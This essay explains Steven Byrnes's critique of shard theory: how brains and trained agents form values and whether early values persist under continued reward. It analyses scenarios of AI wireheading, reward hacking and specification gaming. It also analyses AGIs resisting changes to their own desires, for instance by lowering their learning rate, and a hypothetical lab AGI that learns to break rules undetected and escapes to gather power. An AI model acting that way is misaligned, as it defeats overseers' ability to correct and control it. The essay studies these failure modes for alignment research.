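# Steven Byrnes's critique of shard theory: how brains and trained agents form values, and whether early values last

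## Where do values come from, according to Byrnes and according to shard theory?

Shard theory is an account of how an agent that learns from reward forms its values. Alex Turner and Quintin Pope set it out in 2022, mainly for people but with AI systems in view. They hold that a person's values are many separate influences on decisions, each formed by past rewards and strongest in situations like those where the rewards came. Much of the neuroscience behind the theory comes from Steven Byrnes, who accepts a good part of the theory but doubts that values formed this way will last if the rewards keep coming. The disagreement matters to AI alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, because one hope in that field is to give an AI good values early in training and have them last.

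Byrnes trained as a physicist and is a research fellow at the research organisation Astera, where he works on the safety of AI that would learn and plan the way brains do. Turner was a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) when CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) summarised the theory. Pope was a doctoral student at Oregon State University when he appeared on AXRP (2023), a podcast about AI safety research.

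Byrnes and proponents of shard theory disagree about whether the values an agent acquires early in training last. Suppose developers get an AI to care about people during its first months of training, and it then keeps learning for years from rewards that only roughly track human welfare. Whether it still cares about people at the end depends on what a value physically is inside the agent and what can change it.

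### Byrnes's two subsystems

Byrnes separates the parts of the brain that start out knowing nothing from the rest. In *Two Subsystems* (2026), a post in his series on brain-like AGI (his term for a future general AI that works by the same principles as the human brain), he calls these parts the Learning Subsystem. They are the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala, cerebellum and some other regions, and they make up more than 90% of the brain. Their early output is random and useless, and they learn everything they know within a lifetime.

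The Steering Subsystem is the rest of the brain, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, and the genome builds it more or less ready for use. It contains routines for vomiting and for raising goosebumps in the cold, and in mice it has a circuit that directly triggers running away when a dark shape expands overhead. It also supplies reward. Innate drives, such as pain being bad and food being good when one is hungry, make up the reward function, the fixed rule that scores how well things are going. In Byrnes's deliberately oversimplified comparison, a human brainstem might reward high social status, and a squirrel's might reward burying nuts in the autumn. Much the same learning algorithm would produce two very different animals under those two rewards.

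The Steering Subsystem has no access to ideas such as debt, popularity or soy sauce. The cortex learns those ideas and stores them in neurons that the genome cannot pick out in advance. This raises the question of how the Steering Subsystem's fixed circuitry can respond to a thought about debt.

According to Byrnes, values come from learned predictors called Thought Assessors, of which there may be hundreds or thousands. Each learns to predict one Steering Subsystem signal, such as the signal for tasting something sweet, crying or releasing the stress hormone cortisol. It can draw on anything active in the cortex, so just imagining kittens shivering in the rain can make someone cry. The most important Thought Assessor predicts how good or bad things will be overall. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains agents by reward, call such a predictor a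 value function. Byrnes calls its output a valence guess and treats it as the agent's desires.

The last component is the world model, the agent's learned picture of how things are and what an action would lead to. The cortex builds this model by predicting upcoming sensory input and correcting the model when a prediction is wrong. The cortex also generates thoughts, which for Byrnes include perceptions, memories and plans.

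### One thought about cake

A woman who has eaten cake before sees a slice on the table, and her cortex settles on the thought "I'm going to reach over and eat that." Her world model limits what she can think, since she could not believe she was looking at cake if the table were empty, but it still leaves many thoughts open to her.

The Thought Assessors score the thought at once. One predicts a sweet taste, another predicts that she will need digestive enzymes, and the value function produces a positive valence guess because similar thoughts have come before pleasure. Byrnes compares the set of predictions to a scorecard, which reduces any thought to a standard list of numbers that genetically specified circuits can use.

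The Steering Subsystem combines the scorecard with its own information about hunger, pain and taste, and returns a final valence for the thought. Before she has eaten anything, it has little information of its own, so it mostly passes the valence guess through unchanged. If the final valence is positive, the thought stays in place and her arm moves. If it is negative, the thought is cleared and the cortex produces another, perhaps that the slice is for a guest, which is scored the same way.

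When the cake reaches her tongue, the Steering Subsystem has direct evidence, so it overrides the guess with a signal from its own innate taste and hunger circuits. The difference between the signal and the guess changes the value function. If V(t) is the valence guess at time t and S is the signal that comes back a moment later (0.3 seconds in Byrnes's illustration), learning moves V(t) toward S. In the simplest version, the change is proportional to the error, S − V(t). During an override, S comes from the innate circuits, so stale cake would lower the guess. The rest of the time, S is the next valence guess, so each guess gradually moves toward the one that follows it, which is based on more information.

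This is close to a standard method, temporal-difference learning, which is known to work poorly over long delays. At 0.3 seconds per step, a holiday planned a month ahead is about ten million steps away, but people don't need ten million holidays to learn to look forward to one. Byrnes replies that the relevant idea is active both beforehand and when the reward arrives. The thought "I'm getting lunch" is active on the bus and again at the first bite, so one good lunch can be enough to attach value to that thought.

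The Steering Subsystem can also overrule the valence guess before the outcome occurs. Salt-deprived rats are drawn to cues that predict extremely salty water, even when the valence guess for those cues is negative. In Byrnes's model, a separate Thought Assessor predicts the taste of salt, the Steering Subsystem detects the shortage, and together these outweigh the guess. An account based only on reward and prediction has more trouble explaining this behavior, because the rats have had no rewarding experience of the salt to learn from.

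The value function is different from the "reward model" that companies use to train chatbots. A reward model is a separate network that developers train on people's judgements of which answers are better. Its scores then serve as the reward while the chatbot learns, so it plays the role of the reward function, as the Steering Subsystem does in the brain. The value function is part of the agent. It predicts future reward and changes when the prediction is wrong, so an agent's desires can keep changing even if the reward function stays the same.

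Byrnes applies this account to compassion and justice as well as to cake. In his *New Version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), he argues that every human desire comes, directly or indirectly, from the reward function. One of his arguments is that MuZero, a game-playing program that learns by reinforcement, would make random moves forever if its reward were permanently set to zero, and would never start to fight for justice. On this view, an innate drive lies behind a hunger striker's desire for freedom, just as one lies behind the desire for food, though Byrnes grants that the route from drive to desire is much harder to trace for freedom. The developers of a brain-like AGI would also have to write a reward function, and Byrnes regards choosing the right one as an unsolved problem.

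*The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an article in Asterisk by a brain researcher, calls the two-subsystem model a "remarkable synthesis of the neuroscience literature". But the model starts from a disputed premise, that the cortex learns from scratch. Byrnes counts the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly among those who accept it. He lists most evolutionary psychologists as opponents, including Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who think evolution equipped the cortex with specialised modules. If they are right, that would undermine both Byrnes's account and shard theory, which starts from the same premise.

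### A baby, a pouch of juice and a shard

Turner and Pope make three assumptions about the brain:

- The fine wiring of the cortex starts out essentially random, although the genome may fix its large-scale layout.
- The brain constantly predicts what it will experience next and learns from its mistakes, and in doing so it builds a world model.
- A genetically fixed reward system strengthens the thoughts and mental routines that led to reward, so that they fire more readily in similar contexts.

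Their central example is a baby whose genome provides a simple circuit that issues a reward when the baby is hungry and its taste buds detect sugar. The baby happens to pick up a pouch of apple juice and sip, which triggers the reward. Credit assignment, the process that decides which thoughts or actions to strengthen, then reinforces whatever led up to the sip. At this stage the result is little more than a reflex to move an arm toward a pouch when one is in the middle of view.

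Credit assignment doesn't have to be sophisticated at first. David Udell's *Shard Theory* (2022) suggests a rule simple enough for a primitive brain region to carry out: strengthen every computation that ran in the last thirty seconds and was not already running just before. This rule strengthens many pointless twitches along with useful actions like reaching for juice. Over many rewards, the useful computations become stronger than the rest, because twitches lead to juice no more often than chance.

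The world model then extends the reflex to juice the baby can't see. Once she can represent juice behind her, she may happen to turn round, see the pouch, and grab it. The reward then strengthens both the turning and the grabbing in situations where she believes there is juice behind her. After many such episodes, she has a family of juice-related tendencies linked to a concept of juice. Turner and Pope call this family a juice shard. A shard is any context-triggered influence on decisions that past rewards have formed, and the simple reflexes inside it are subshards.

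Planning develops later in the same way, as crude planning routines bring rewards and so grow stronger. A planner has to settle on one course of action, because a baby who turns toward the juice, then toward a friendly adult, then back to the juice gets neither. Turner and Pope say that shards "bid" for plans. An active juice shard raises the chance of plans that the world model predicts will end in juice, and other active shards do the same for other plans. Bidding is a metaphor for influence on the planner, and does not mean that shards are little agents inside the head. Turner and Pope guess that most shards are optimisers only in the sense that a thermostat is one.

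An important point in shard theory is that the baby's juice shard bids for juice rather than for reward. When the reward arrived, the computations active in her brain were about juice. None were about her sugar circuit, so credit assignment had no thoughts about that circuit to strengthen. She therefore comes to want juice, and would have no particular wish for a wire in her brain that triggered the reward directly. Turner had made the general argument about AI systems in an earlier essay, "Reward is not the optimization target".

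The same pattern is supposed to explain grander values. In CHAI's example of friendship, a friend's smile triggers a reward, which strengthens the decision to visit the friend or tell a joke. Turner and Pope also discuss the philosopher Peter Singer's drowning child. Most people would ruin their shoes to save a child in front of them, but few send the price of the shoes to save one far away. Shard theory's explanation is that people were mostly face to face with children when they received the rewards that built their concern, so a visible child triggers it most strongly. The explanation is neat, but perhaps too easy to construct. Turner and Pope call their account of the baby highly specific speculation, and they admit they do not understand how the brain works out a penalty for something as modern as an embarrassing text message.

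*Social Agency* (2026) also questions the role of planning in both accounts. Byrnes gives the example of forming a plan to order a cake, and the essay proposes that he is instead following a socially learned association between thinking about food and ordering it. It raises the same objection to shard theorists, who say general planning grows out of planning small movements. If the objection is sound, both accounts give too much credit to planning with a world model and too little to habits picked up from other people. The objection leaves open which rewards, if any, keep those habits going.

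### Why the order of training might matter

In shard theory, what an agent learns from a reward depends on what it was thinking and doing when the reward came. That depends on the shards it already has, so early accidents can compound. Lawrence Chan's *Shard Theory in Nine Theses* (2022), an outsider's summary and critique, lists among the theory's main claims that an agent's final values are strongly path dependent, meaning they depend on the order and accidents of training as well as on the reward function.

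Path dependence clearly occurs in some cases. Chan gives the example of an agent that estimates how much reward each action leads to, always takes the action with the highest estimate, and starts with estimates that are all too low. Suppose its estimate for every route through a maze starts at 0, the first route it tries gives a reward of 1, and another would give 10. The agent follows the first route forever. Chan also cites work in which researchers fine-tuned the same BERT language model several times, changing only the random seed and the order of the examples, and got versions that generalised differently. Shard theorists go further and expect a large degree of path dependence in the values that almost all current reinforcement learning methods produce.

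Shard theorists hope that, if an AI's final values can be reliably predicted from a description of its training, developers could start with the values they want and work out a sequence of situations and rewards that would produce them. Chan lists this as a separate thesis. Turner sketched such a curriculum for an AI that cares about diamonds.

The two claims are in tension, because a process that is sensitive to small accidents is hard to steer. Chan agrees that a suitable training sequence exists in principle but expects it to be hard to find. He points to small networks that learned modular addition (clock arithmetic). Every update in every run used the same full dataset, so the order of examples could not matter, but the networks still learned different internal solutions depending on their random starting point. A method for adding numbers is very different from a value, but the example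 shows that controlling the data and its order does not guarantee control over what a network learns.

### How much the two accounts share

Shard theory resembles Byrnes's view partly because it drew on it. When a reader said the theory seemed to be mostly Byrnes's view of the brain under a catchier name, one of its two authors agreed that it "inherits an enormous amount from Steve's picture of the brain". He added that he knew of no neuroscience on which he and Byrnes disagreed. He said shard theory differed in emphasis, focusing on how several optimising processes in one mind interact and bargain, where biases and self-reflection come from, how moral reflection might be a deliberation among shards, and how something wanted at first only as a means can become a lasting value in itself. He also expected the theory to apply to AI systems generally.

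Chan distinguished the two models more sharply. As he described it, shard theory allows only the rewards, the learning algorithms and a few reactions to stimuli to be innate, while Byrnes's Steering Subsystem has hardcoded social instincts and complex drives such as disgust and awe. Replying under the post, Byrnes called the contrast confused and more or less endorsed the restriction that Chan had presented as unique to shard theory.

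Byrnes used disgust to explain why, splitting it into three parts: one that is innate, one that belongs to the learned world model, and one that a person learns within a lifetime and stores in the Learning Subsystem, but outside the world model proper. He likened the third part to a trained "head", an extra output that engineers attach to a network to predict one particular thing. In his wider model, it acts as a Thought Assessor. Suppose a diner hears that there was a rat in the stew. The diner needs a world model to understand what that means, the trained head connects that knowledge to disgust, and the brainstem supplies the reaction. Sour milk can trigger disgust without the learned steps, because the hardcoded system in the brainstem receives tastes and smells directly. The question of whether disgust is innate or learned therefore has no single answer. Byrnes thought awe was probably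 similar. He had no firm view on deference to authority. A child could learn "Don't mess with Elodie or she'll beat me up" from ordinary rewards, but he suspected that some innate reactions also help to form status hierarchies.

Byrnes and shard theory still differ over how much the innate part contains. Turner and Pope call the brain's reward circuitry crude. In a comment on Geoffrey Miller's *The Heritability of Human Values* (2022), which criticises shard theory using behaviour genetics, Byrnes said he would not have chosen that word. He guessed that the innate reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of simplified code, compared with millions or billions for everything an adult likes. Though a small fraction of the total, that is still a lot of circuitry, and he thinks some of it makes people kind. In *Two Subsystems* he points to high-functioning sociopaths, who understand the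 world well but seem to lack some of the usual social instincts. An AI would have no such instincts unless its developers worked out how they function and built them in.

In the same comment, Byrnes complained that Turner and Pope say "values" where he would say "desires". The complaint is partly about wording, since their definition counts a fondness for doughnuts as a value. But in his model, a desire is the current output of a predictor that is still learning. Turner and Pope's story of the baby is mostly about reward strengthening whatever came before it. In Byrnes's account, each outcome moves the predictor's estimate toward the actual result, so a desire weakens when the outcome is worse than predicted.

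## Does continued reward overwrite an agent's early values?

Turner and Byrnes agree that training an agent with reward doesn't have to make it want reward. Byrnes is less confident than Turner that the agent's other desires can last as it continues to receive rewards.

### What reward does to an agent

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argued that reward changes how an agent thinks, and that the agent need not care about reward at all. Many researchers at the time expected a very capable AI trained by reinforcement learning to treat reward as its goal. Such an AI might turn to wireheading, which means seizing the reward signal itself instead of doing what its designers meant to reward. Turner thought this view confused a training tool with a goal.

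The reasoning is the same as for the baby who came to want juice. When someone goes for pizza with friends after work, the first bite strengthens thoughts such as "the shop is nearby" or "this evening will be fun". But if someone walked to the shop thinking about setting off their own reward circuitry, credit assignment would strengthen that thought too, and after enough such evenings they might care mostly about reward.

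Turner applies the same reasoning to a robot whose trainer presses a reward button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Suppose the robot works out what the button does and considers pressing it. Pressing would strengthen the habit of pressing, and a robot that cares about tidying can predict that it would then tidy less, so it has a reason to leave the button alone. But early in training, the robot can't yet make that prediction. If it bumped into the button then, the reward would make it more likely to press it again. Turner therefore recommends keeping the button out of reach until the robot can predict how pressing it would change its behavior.

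Turner said in 2025 that his argument was never about specification gaming, which means scoring well on the reward function in a way its designers did not want. A comment under *Physics of RL* (2026), an essay on when training produces reward-seeking, describes two ways an AI could go wrong if a developer rewarded it according to a user's heart rate, sleep and step count. The AI could set its own reward signal to infinity, which is wireheading. Or it could leave the signal alone and force the user to exercise forever on pain of death, which would be specification gaming. Byrnes treats wireheading as one special case of specification gaming, so most of what worries him remains even if Turner is right.

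Turner has also withdrawn one of his supporting points. He had argued that credit assignment couldn't strengthen thoughts about reward early in training, because the agent wouldn't have any yet. But the text used in pretraining, a language model's initial training, includes discussion of reward, so the model may have such thoughts before reinforcement learning begins. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect ordinary training to make it an AI's main goal.

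### Byrnes's amendments and the two learning algorithms

In the comments on Turner's essay, Byrnes said he basically agreed, but he would have weakened the claim that an agent won't try to maximise reward to say that it won't necessarily do so. He would also have limited the claim to a class of model-based agents, meaning agents that plan with a world model, because reinforcement learning covers such different methods that he was reluctant to say anything about all of them. He includes human learning within a lifetime in that class.

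Turner later added a note saying that the essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly and don't require it to plan. Byrnes therefore wanted to make the claim about a different class of agents from the one Turner had mainly analysed. This distinction may not matter much, because, as a contribution to the discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target?* (2024) points out, a model-free method can train a network that learns to plan for reward internally, while a model-based method can produce an agent that doesn't optimise reward. The outcome depends on the data, the computing power and how far training runs, which supports Byrnes's weaker wording.

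Byrnes's caution comes from how he thinks a brain-like agent learns. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), he describes two learning algorithms that run throughout life. One updates beliefs. If someone tells him the capital of Uganda is Kampala, that changes his world model but not his desires. The other updates desires by correcting the value function, as in the cake example. It can remove desires as well as create them. For example, a person with depression may stop enjoying a hobby and then lose the wish to do it.

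The desire-updating algorithm responds only to reward, not to what the designers intended or which desire came first. It therefore keeps pulling desires toward whatever the reward function scores highly, a process Byrnes compares to a river that "wants to flow into the sea." This includes behavior that the reward function scores highly by mistake. If human approval is part of the reward function, for example, an agent could score well by kidnapping people's families to force them to approve.

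This is compatible with Turner's pizza example. At any moment, Byrnes's agent plans according to its current desires, which may be about friends or tidying rather than reward. But the process that edits those desires is also part of the system, and over time the system as a whole moves toward maximising reward. An agent could never want reward for its own sake and still end up exploiting every loophole in its reward function.

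The pull lasts only as long as the agent keeps learning. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, say that developers train most deployed reinforcement learning systems and then freeze them, retraining only when performance drops. Such a system's desires stop changing at release. The researchers argue that freezing agents is a mistake, because conditions keep changing after deployment and the best agents would never stop adapting. Byrnes likewise expects brain-like AGI to learn continuously, so he doesn't count on release to end the pull.

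### An illustration with two activities

A small calculation shows how one experience can overturn an established preference. The numbers are an illustration and come from neither Byrnes nor Turner. An agent can choose between activity A, which its developers want and which pays a reward of 1, and activity B, a loophole that pays 5. It keeps an estimate V of the reward from each, starting at 0, and normally picks the activity with the higher estimate. After each try it applies the rule

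V ← V + α(r − V)

where r is the reward it received and α is the learning rate, here 0.5. Each try therefore moves the estimate halfway to the actual reward. Suppose the agent happens to begin with A.

| After | V(A) | V(B) | Preferred activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One try of A | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Two tries of A | 0.75 | 0 | A |
| Three tries of A | 0.875 | 0 | A |
| One try of B | 0.875 | 2.5 | B |

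As long as the agent never tries B, V(B) stays at 0 and the agent prefers A, however long training lasts. A single try of B raises V(B) above V(A) and reverses the preference, even though A's reward hasn't changed. More practice at A can't reverse it again, because V(A) can never rise above 1.

Chan's maze agent, which kept taking the first route it found, avoided this because it never explored. Most learning agents explore at least a little. If an agent has a 1% chance of trying B at each step, the probability that it still hasn't tried B after n steps is 0.99ⁿ, which is about one half after 69 steps and about 5% after 300. With a chance of one in 100,000, the probability still falls to about 5% after 300,000 steps, so luck is unlikely to protect the early values of an agent that runs for years.

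Byrnes makes a similar point about people in *Heritability, behaviorism, and within-lifetime RL* (2023). He contrasts a "learn-then-get-stuck" story, in which childhood fixes a person's patterns of thought and behavior, with a continuous-learning story, in which those patterns keep adjusting to the person's innate rewards. He mostly believes the continuous-learning story, because a long life involves a lot of what he calls "shaking the jar". People move house, change jobs, make new friends and fall in love, and each change makes them try ways of living they might never have chosen in advance.

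One reader replied that the range of possible experiences is so large that reaching a distant part of it could take more than a lifetime. The 1% figure in the illustration doesn't account for this difficulty. Early habits can also reduce the chance of finding alternatives. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a "rich-get-richer" effect, in which the solution a model learns can depend on the strategies it happens to explore first. Byrnes grants that a person who would have loved being a soil conservation technician may never become one because they never tried it, but he regards such cases as exceptions. How common they are for an AI would depend on how easily it could find the high-reward options by chance.

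### Avoiding an experience on purpose

An agent with a world model can avoid B deliberately, because it can learn that B gives a reward of 5, perhaps from a description, without coming to want B. Byrnes illustrates the distinction with Carol, who might or might not take cocaine. To predict what she will do, he would ask whether the thought "I'm going to do cocaine" appeals to her when it comes to mind, not whether cocaine would be rewarding or whether she believes it would be. Carol can be sure that the drug would feel wonderful and still dislike the idea of taking it.

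Byrnes has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to get addicted. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he calls this deliberate incomplete exploration, which means that an agent avoids situations that it predicts would change its desires in a way it doesn't want. To do this, the agent has to understand how it learns and be able to act on that understanding.

He argues that any capable agent would probably have this ability. An agent that had to try everything would eventually drop an anvil on its own head, so designers would build agents to foresee such results and avoid them. The same foresight would let an agent decline cocaine or a chance to wirehead. In the illustration, the chance of trying B would fall from 1% to nearly zero, and V(B) could stay at 0 indefinitely.

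An agent's existing goals can give it a reason to resist changes to its desires. Byrnes imagines a man who desperately wants to prevent nuclear war and is making steady progress on a disarmament project that will take years. Someone offers him a drug or a meditation workshop that would leave him blissfully content with the world as it is. He refuses because he would then stop working on disarmament. Keeping his goal is instrumentally useful, meaning that it helps him achieve the goal, so he doesn't need a separate wish to stay the same person. The same holds for almost any goal about the distant future, so Byrnes expects AGIs to resist changes to their desires by default. They would also have options that people lack, such as lowering their own learning rate or undoing an update before it takes effect. Whether this resistance is good depends on which desires the agent is protecting.

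Byrnes warns that the argument isn't airtight, because an agent may have other desires that lead it to accept or even seek a change. Radical teenagers may tell their friends to shoot them if they ever become conservative, but many adults look back on decades of changing desires and think they have grown wiser. Byrnes admits that a cynic could call this a rationalisation of changes they couldn't prevent. One reader doubted that the example would apply to AGIs far more intelligent than people, and suggested that ordinary people don't pursue their goals hard enough to think of protecting them. The objection has some force, since the disarmament campaigner's strong commitment to one result is what makes him resist. Byrnes's example shows that intelligent agents can welcome changes in their desires, but not how often more single-minded ones would.

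An agent could also fail to protect its goals because it explores before thinking through the consequences. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* (2023) sketches how this might lead to wireheading. A highly capable agent gets extra reward for exploring. It learns that reinforcement learning is shaping it, finds out where its reward is stored, and becomes curious about setting the number very high. It can do so, and its curiosity suppresses the thought that the experiment would change its goals. This story requires eight conditions to hold together, so it is unlikely in any particular case but still plausible. The post concludes that developers need to show why training "cannot possibly" find wireheading. A commenter thought this asked too much because exploration is partly random. In the commenter's view, the most anyone can show is that an agent is very unlikely to try wireheading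 before it can foresee the result.

### When every task contains a small loophole

Deliberate avoidance works best when the dangerous situation is rare and easy to recognise. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that incomplete exploration would make an agent value its task instead of reward only if the two matched perfectly in practice. Byrnes replied with a case in which they match closely at first. After a few early rewards, the agent might want to complete the task, to get reward, or both. If it mostly wants to complete the task and by then understands its own situation, it could avoid the unusual cases in which completing the task and getting reward diverge, and so never receive the rewards that would change what it wants.

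Another commenter pointed out that the mismatch may be small but constant. An AI trained on human feedback can almost always score slightly better by working out which answer the human will rate highest, and that answer will often differ a little from the most helpful one. Such an AI encounters the loophole in every conversation, so it would have to stop working to avoid it.

In the illustration, suppose A has reached its full value of 1, and a slightly flattering version of A pays 1.1. Because the two are so alike, the agent's estimate for the flattering version would probably also start near 1. One try moves that estimate to 1.05, and the agent now prefers flattery. Byrnes accepted that a consistently higher reward favours the policy that earns it, other things being equal, but replied that they may not be equal. For instance, regularisation, a family of training methods that favour some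 solutions over others, often simpler ones, could outweigh a small difference in reward. He is right that this can happen, but the training method would then provide the protection, and the agent's foresight would contribute little.

### Does enough training select for reward-seeking?

Chan's case for reward-seeking is based on selection, since reinforcement learning favours agents that score highly in training. On a single narrow task, many simple goals can match the reward perfectly. If the agent receives reward exactly when it reaches a target, and the target is the only red object, then an agent that likes red things does as well as one that likes reward. Fewer of these substitutes keep matching the reward as the range of tasks grows, so Chan expects training to weed out agents that pursue imperfect substitutes in favour of agents that aim at reward directly.

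Byrnes answered that developers also select, because they will choose training methods that avoid wireheading if they can. He denied that real-world training ever converges to a point where more experience would change nothing, because there is always more to discover. He has never tried cocaine, for example. He thought developers might be able to raise a young AI in a "wirehead-proof crib" until it could avoid the addiction itself. He suggested that he and Chan could agree that wireheading is a possible but not inevitable failure.

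Chan was not fully reassured, arguing that developers who stop training when a second measure of good behavior looks high are still selecting for a combination of the reward and that measure. Turner disagreed because the second measure only affects which version of the agent developers keep and never adjusts anything inside it. Picking the best of twelve training runs supplies at most log₂ 12 (about 3.6) bits of information, which is very little for specifying a goal.

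Turner also objected that agents often fail to maximise reward even during training, because training can reinforce only what happens. He imagined that AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, could earn a million points through a glitch that required 300 precise actions in a row. Even with a 50% chance of getting each action right, the program would have about a one in 10⁹⁰ chance of performing the whole sequence. The program would not find this loophole in any realistic amount of training, unlike the one with a 1% chance per step. If a program could instead discover the glitch by reasoning about the game, whether it used the glitch would depend on its existing values.

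Chan and Turner ended up closer than their argument might suggest. Chan thought reward hacking was quite likely to emerge by default, but nowhere near inevitable. Turner gave a 2–5% chance that agents would make decisions mainly based on something very close to reward, and about a 60% chance that they would care about reward at least somewhat for its own sake.

A later mathematical model in *Physics of RL* supports part of Chan's reasoning. It tracks how often an agent reasons about reward in each training environment, and how well the agent performs with and without that reasoning. In the model, practice in one environment also carries over to similar ones. Adding environments to the simulations made reward-seeking more likely to take over, and with enough environments it could do so even if it was very rare at the start. This result assumes that reasoning about reward improves performance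 on average and carries over between environments at least as well as task-specific skills do. Turner and Chan disagree about roughly these assumptions, so the model is mainly useful for identifying what to measure. *Physics of RL* calls several of its assumptions unrealistic and proposes testing them on language models.

### Raspberries and blueberries

In the discussion of Turner's essay, a commenter noticed that two accounts of how an agent would preserve its goals give opposite predictions. The example is an agent that likes raspberries and expects a large reward for picking blueberries. According to Byrnes, the agent should avoid blueberries, because the reward would make it want them. According to *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper on how trained systems can acquire goals of their own, it should pick the blueberries so that training doesn't change its liking for raspberries.

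Byrnes explained that the predictions assume different kinds of learning. The 2019 paper mostly assumes a process that updates the agent at the end of each episode, a complete attempt at a task, which he likened to evolution. An animal with a gene for liking raspberries might do best to leave as many descendants as possible, even if it ate fewer raspberries itself, because its descendants would carry the gene. Similarly, an agent whose whole policy survives or disappears according to its score has a reason to score well at everything. Byrnes was picturing an agent that learns continuously, like a person within one lifetime. Each rewarding blueberry would make that agent value blueberries more, so it should avoid them for the same reason he avoids cigarettes.

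Another participant restated the difference in terms of what training selects. If training keeps or discards whole policies, an agent protects its values by getting as much reward as it can. If training strengthens particular parts of a policy, the agent should collect reward for the things it already values and turn down reward for anything else, even if this lowers its total score. The participant half-jokingly proposed a test that mixed both kinds of training and told the agent which kind each episode used. An agent that consistently scored higher in the whole-policy episodes would probably be reasoning about how training would change it.

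## What do people and today's AI models show about whether values last?

People receive rewards all their lives, yet many stay kind even when cruelty would benefit them and nobody would find out. If reward keeps shifting people's desires toward whatever brings more reward, their kindness needs an explanation. Byrnes offers one, though much of it is hypothesis.

### Compassion when nobody is watching

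In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes imagines that Omega, an all-powerful being, visits him every day with a button. On the first day, the button would put an annoying speck of dust in the eye of an alien too far away to ever affect him. In exchange, Omega would prevent 100,000 people from catching HIV. Byrnes would press it. The offers then get worse, and by the tenth day the button would vaporise a planet of billions of peaceful aliens and get his spouse a small bubble tea. He would refuse, even though no one would ever know.

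Byrnes compares this with an AGI in a lab that sometimes breaks rules without getting caught, starting with small, deniable cases. Each success leads to reward, so the AGI gradually comes to like breaking rules undetected, until it copies itself out of the lab and starts gathering power. Both Byrnes and the AGI get increasingly antisocial options with no outside penalty, but only the AGI's desires shift toward them.

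Byrnes traces the difference to the reward function. The AGI has what he calls a behaviorist reward, which depends only on outward behavior and the state of the world, not on what the agent is thinking. It gets no negative reward unless someone catches it. Byrnes's own reward function is non-behaviorist, because just thinking about the suffering aliens is as immediately unpleasant to him as stubbing a toe. Pressing the button would therefore feel bad to him even in complete secrecy.

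Rewards that depend on what an agent is thinking don't guarantee good behavior. Curiosity is one such reward, and Byrnes expects a curiosity drive to make an AI less safe. Compassion needs something more, because a person could still unlearn it by profiting from harm to people who are absent.

Byrnes suggests that the Steering Subsystem, the innate part of the brain, contains simple detectors for human faces, voices and touch. These train a learned detector, which comes to respond to thoughts about people as well. The innate detectors correct the learned one only while someone is present, but the learned one still responds to thoughts about people who are absent. In the rule V ← V + α(r − V), this would be like setting the learning rate α to 0 whenever the person is absent. Someone who gains by cheating an absent friend therefore doesn't learn that the friend's feelings don't matter.

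Some of Byrnes's account is well established. Pain and food act as rewards without any learning, and animals learn to respond to cues that predict them. But the account centres on a reaction he calls the "thinking-of-a-conspecific flag" (a conspecific is a member of one's own species), which he labels as hypothesised. He gives no measurements showing that learning pauses when people are absent, and the Omega story depends on his guess about what he would do.

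One reader thought that at least 1–5% of people would keep pressing the button. The reader argued that most people behave well because they depend on others and usually get caught when they misbehave, and that states with no higher power to punish them have behaved terribly, as in the colonisation of Africa. Byrnes agreed. He uses human kindness to show that lasting compassion is possible, and makes no claim about how common it is. Even a few people who stay kind when nobody is watching would support that possibility, but they wouldn't show that his mechanism keeps them kind.

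### Fears that confirm themselves

Phobias also survive a lot of experience. In the cake example, the taste on the woman's tongue corrected her valence guess. Byrnes thinks a fear of spiders may never get such a correction, because the Thought Assessor that predicts bodily arousal can also trigger it. When the person thinks of a spider, the assessor predicts arousal, the Steering Subsystem produces it, and the prediction turns out to be right. No innate circuit signals that garden spiders are harmless, so the fear can last through thousands of harmless encounters. Changing it may take carefully designed exposure therapy.

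Phobias observably persist, and this loop is Byrnes's hypothesis about why. He considers such cases exceptions, along with the regional accent a person picks up in childhood, which he mentions in *Heritability, behaviorism, and within-lifetime RL*. Ordinary conditioning is usually easier to undo. For example, a mouse that has learned to link the smell of cheese with eating will generally lose the response soon after the smell stops predicting food.

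Byrnes also cites changes in adults. People can behave very differently with their families than with their friends, and American opinion on gay marriage has changed a lot, though he exaggerates when he says that almost everybody used to oppose it and almost nobody does now. This shift is weaker evidence of changed values than of changed opinions, because someone who cared about fairness all along could change their mind about gay marriage after learning more about gay couples.

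Another of Byrnes's observations supports the idea that values last. In *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* (2023), he says a person can have a secret desire for years, never act on it, and still have it after millions of other thoughts. He guesses this is because the brain's method of updating desires is fairly crude. Early desires may also last because nothing ever tests them, as in the illustration with two activities.

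### Morality learned from culture

A reader of Byrnes's 2025 essay argued that much of morality comes from culture rather than from innate social instincts. For most of history, almost nobody objected to slavery, even people who saw slaves suffer every day. Few people today object to eating meat. Utilitarianism, which asks people to weigh everyone's welfare equally, would have seemed strange to almost anyone before the eighteenth century, but some people now feel its demands viscerally. The reader thought that people learn such ideas through language and reasoning, and that the ideas then gradually change what they want.

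Byrnes replied that people absorb culture because innate drives make them want to, and that they especially copy people they regard as high-status. He also thought the reader overstated how unnatural utilitarian compassion is. He argued that every moral or political movement draws on some innate motive, such as compassion, spite or a sense of justice, which is why none campaigns for trees to have an even number of leaves. He granted that these motives conflict and that where people end up may be "underdetermined".

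As for slavery, Byrnes said that indifference to suffering is the default and compassion is what needs explaining. This doesn't fully answer the objection. Slaves had faces and voices and lived near their owners, so the innate detectors he proposes should have responded to them. Either other motives often outweighed the resulting compassion, or culture can affect whose suffering triggers it. People also often adopt utilitarianism as adults after hearing an argument, which is hard to explain for any theory that gives childhood the main role in forming values.

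### Do heritable values contradict shard theory?

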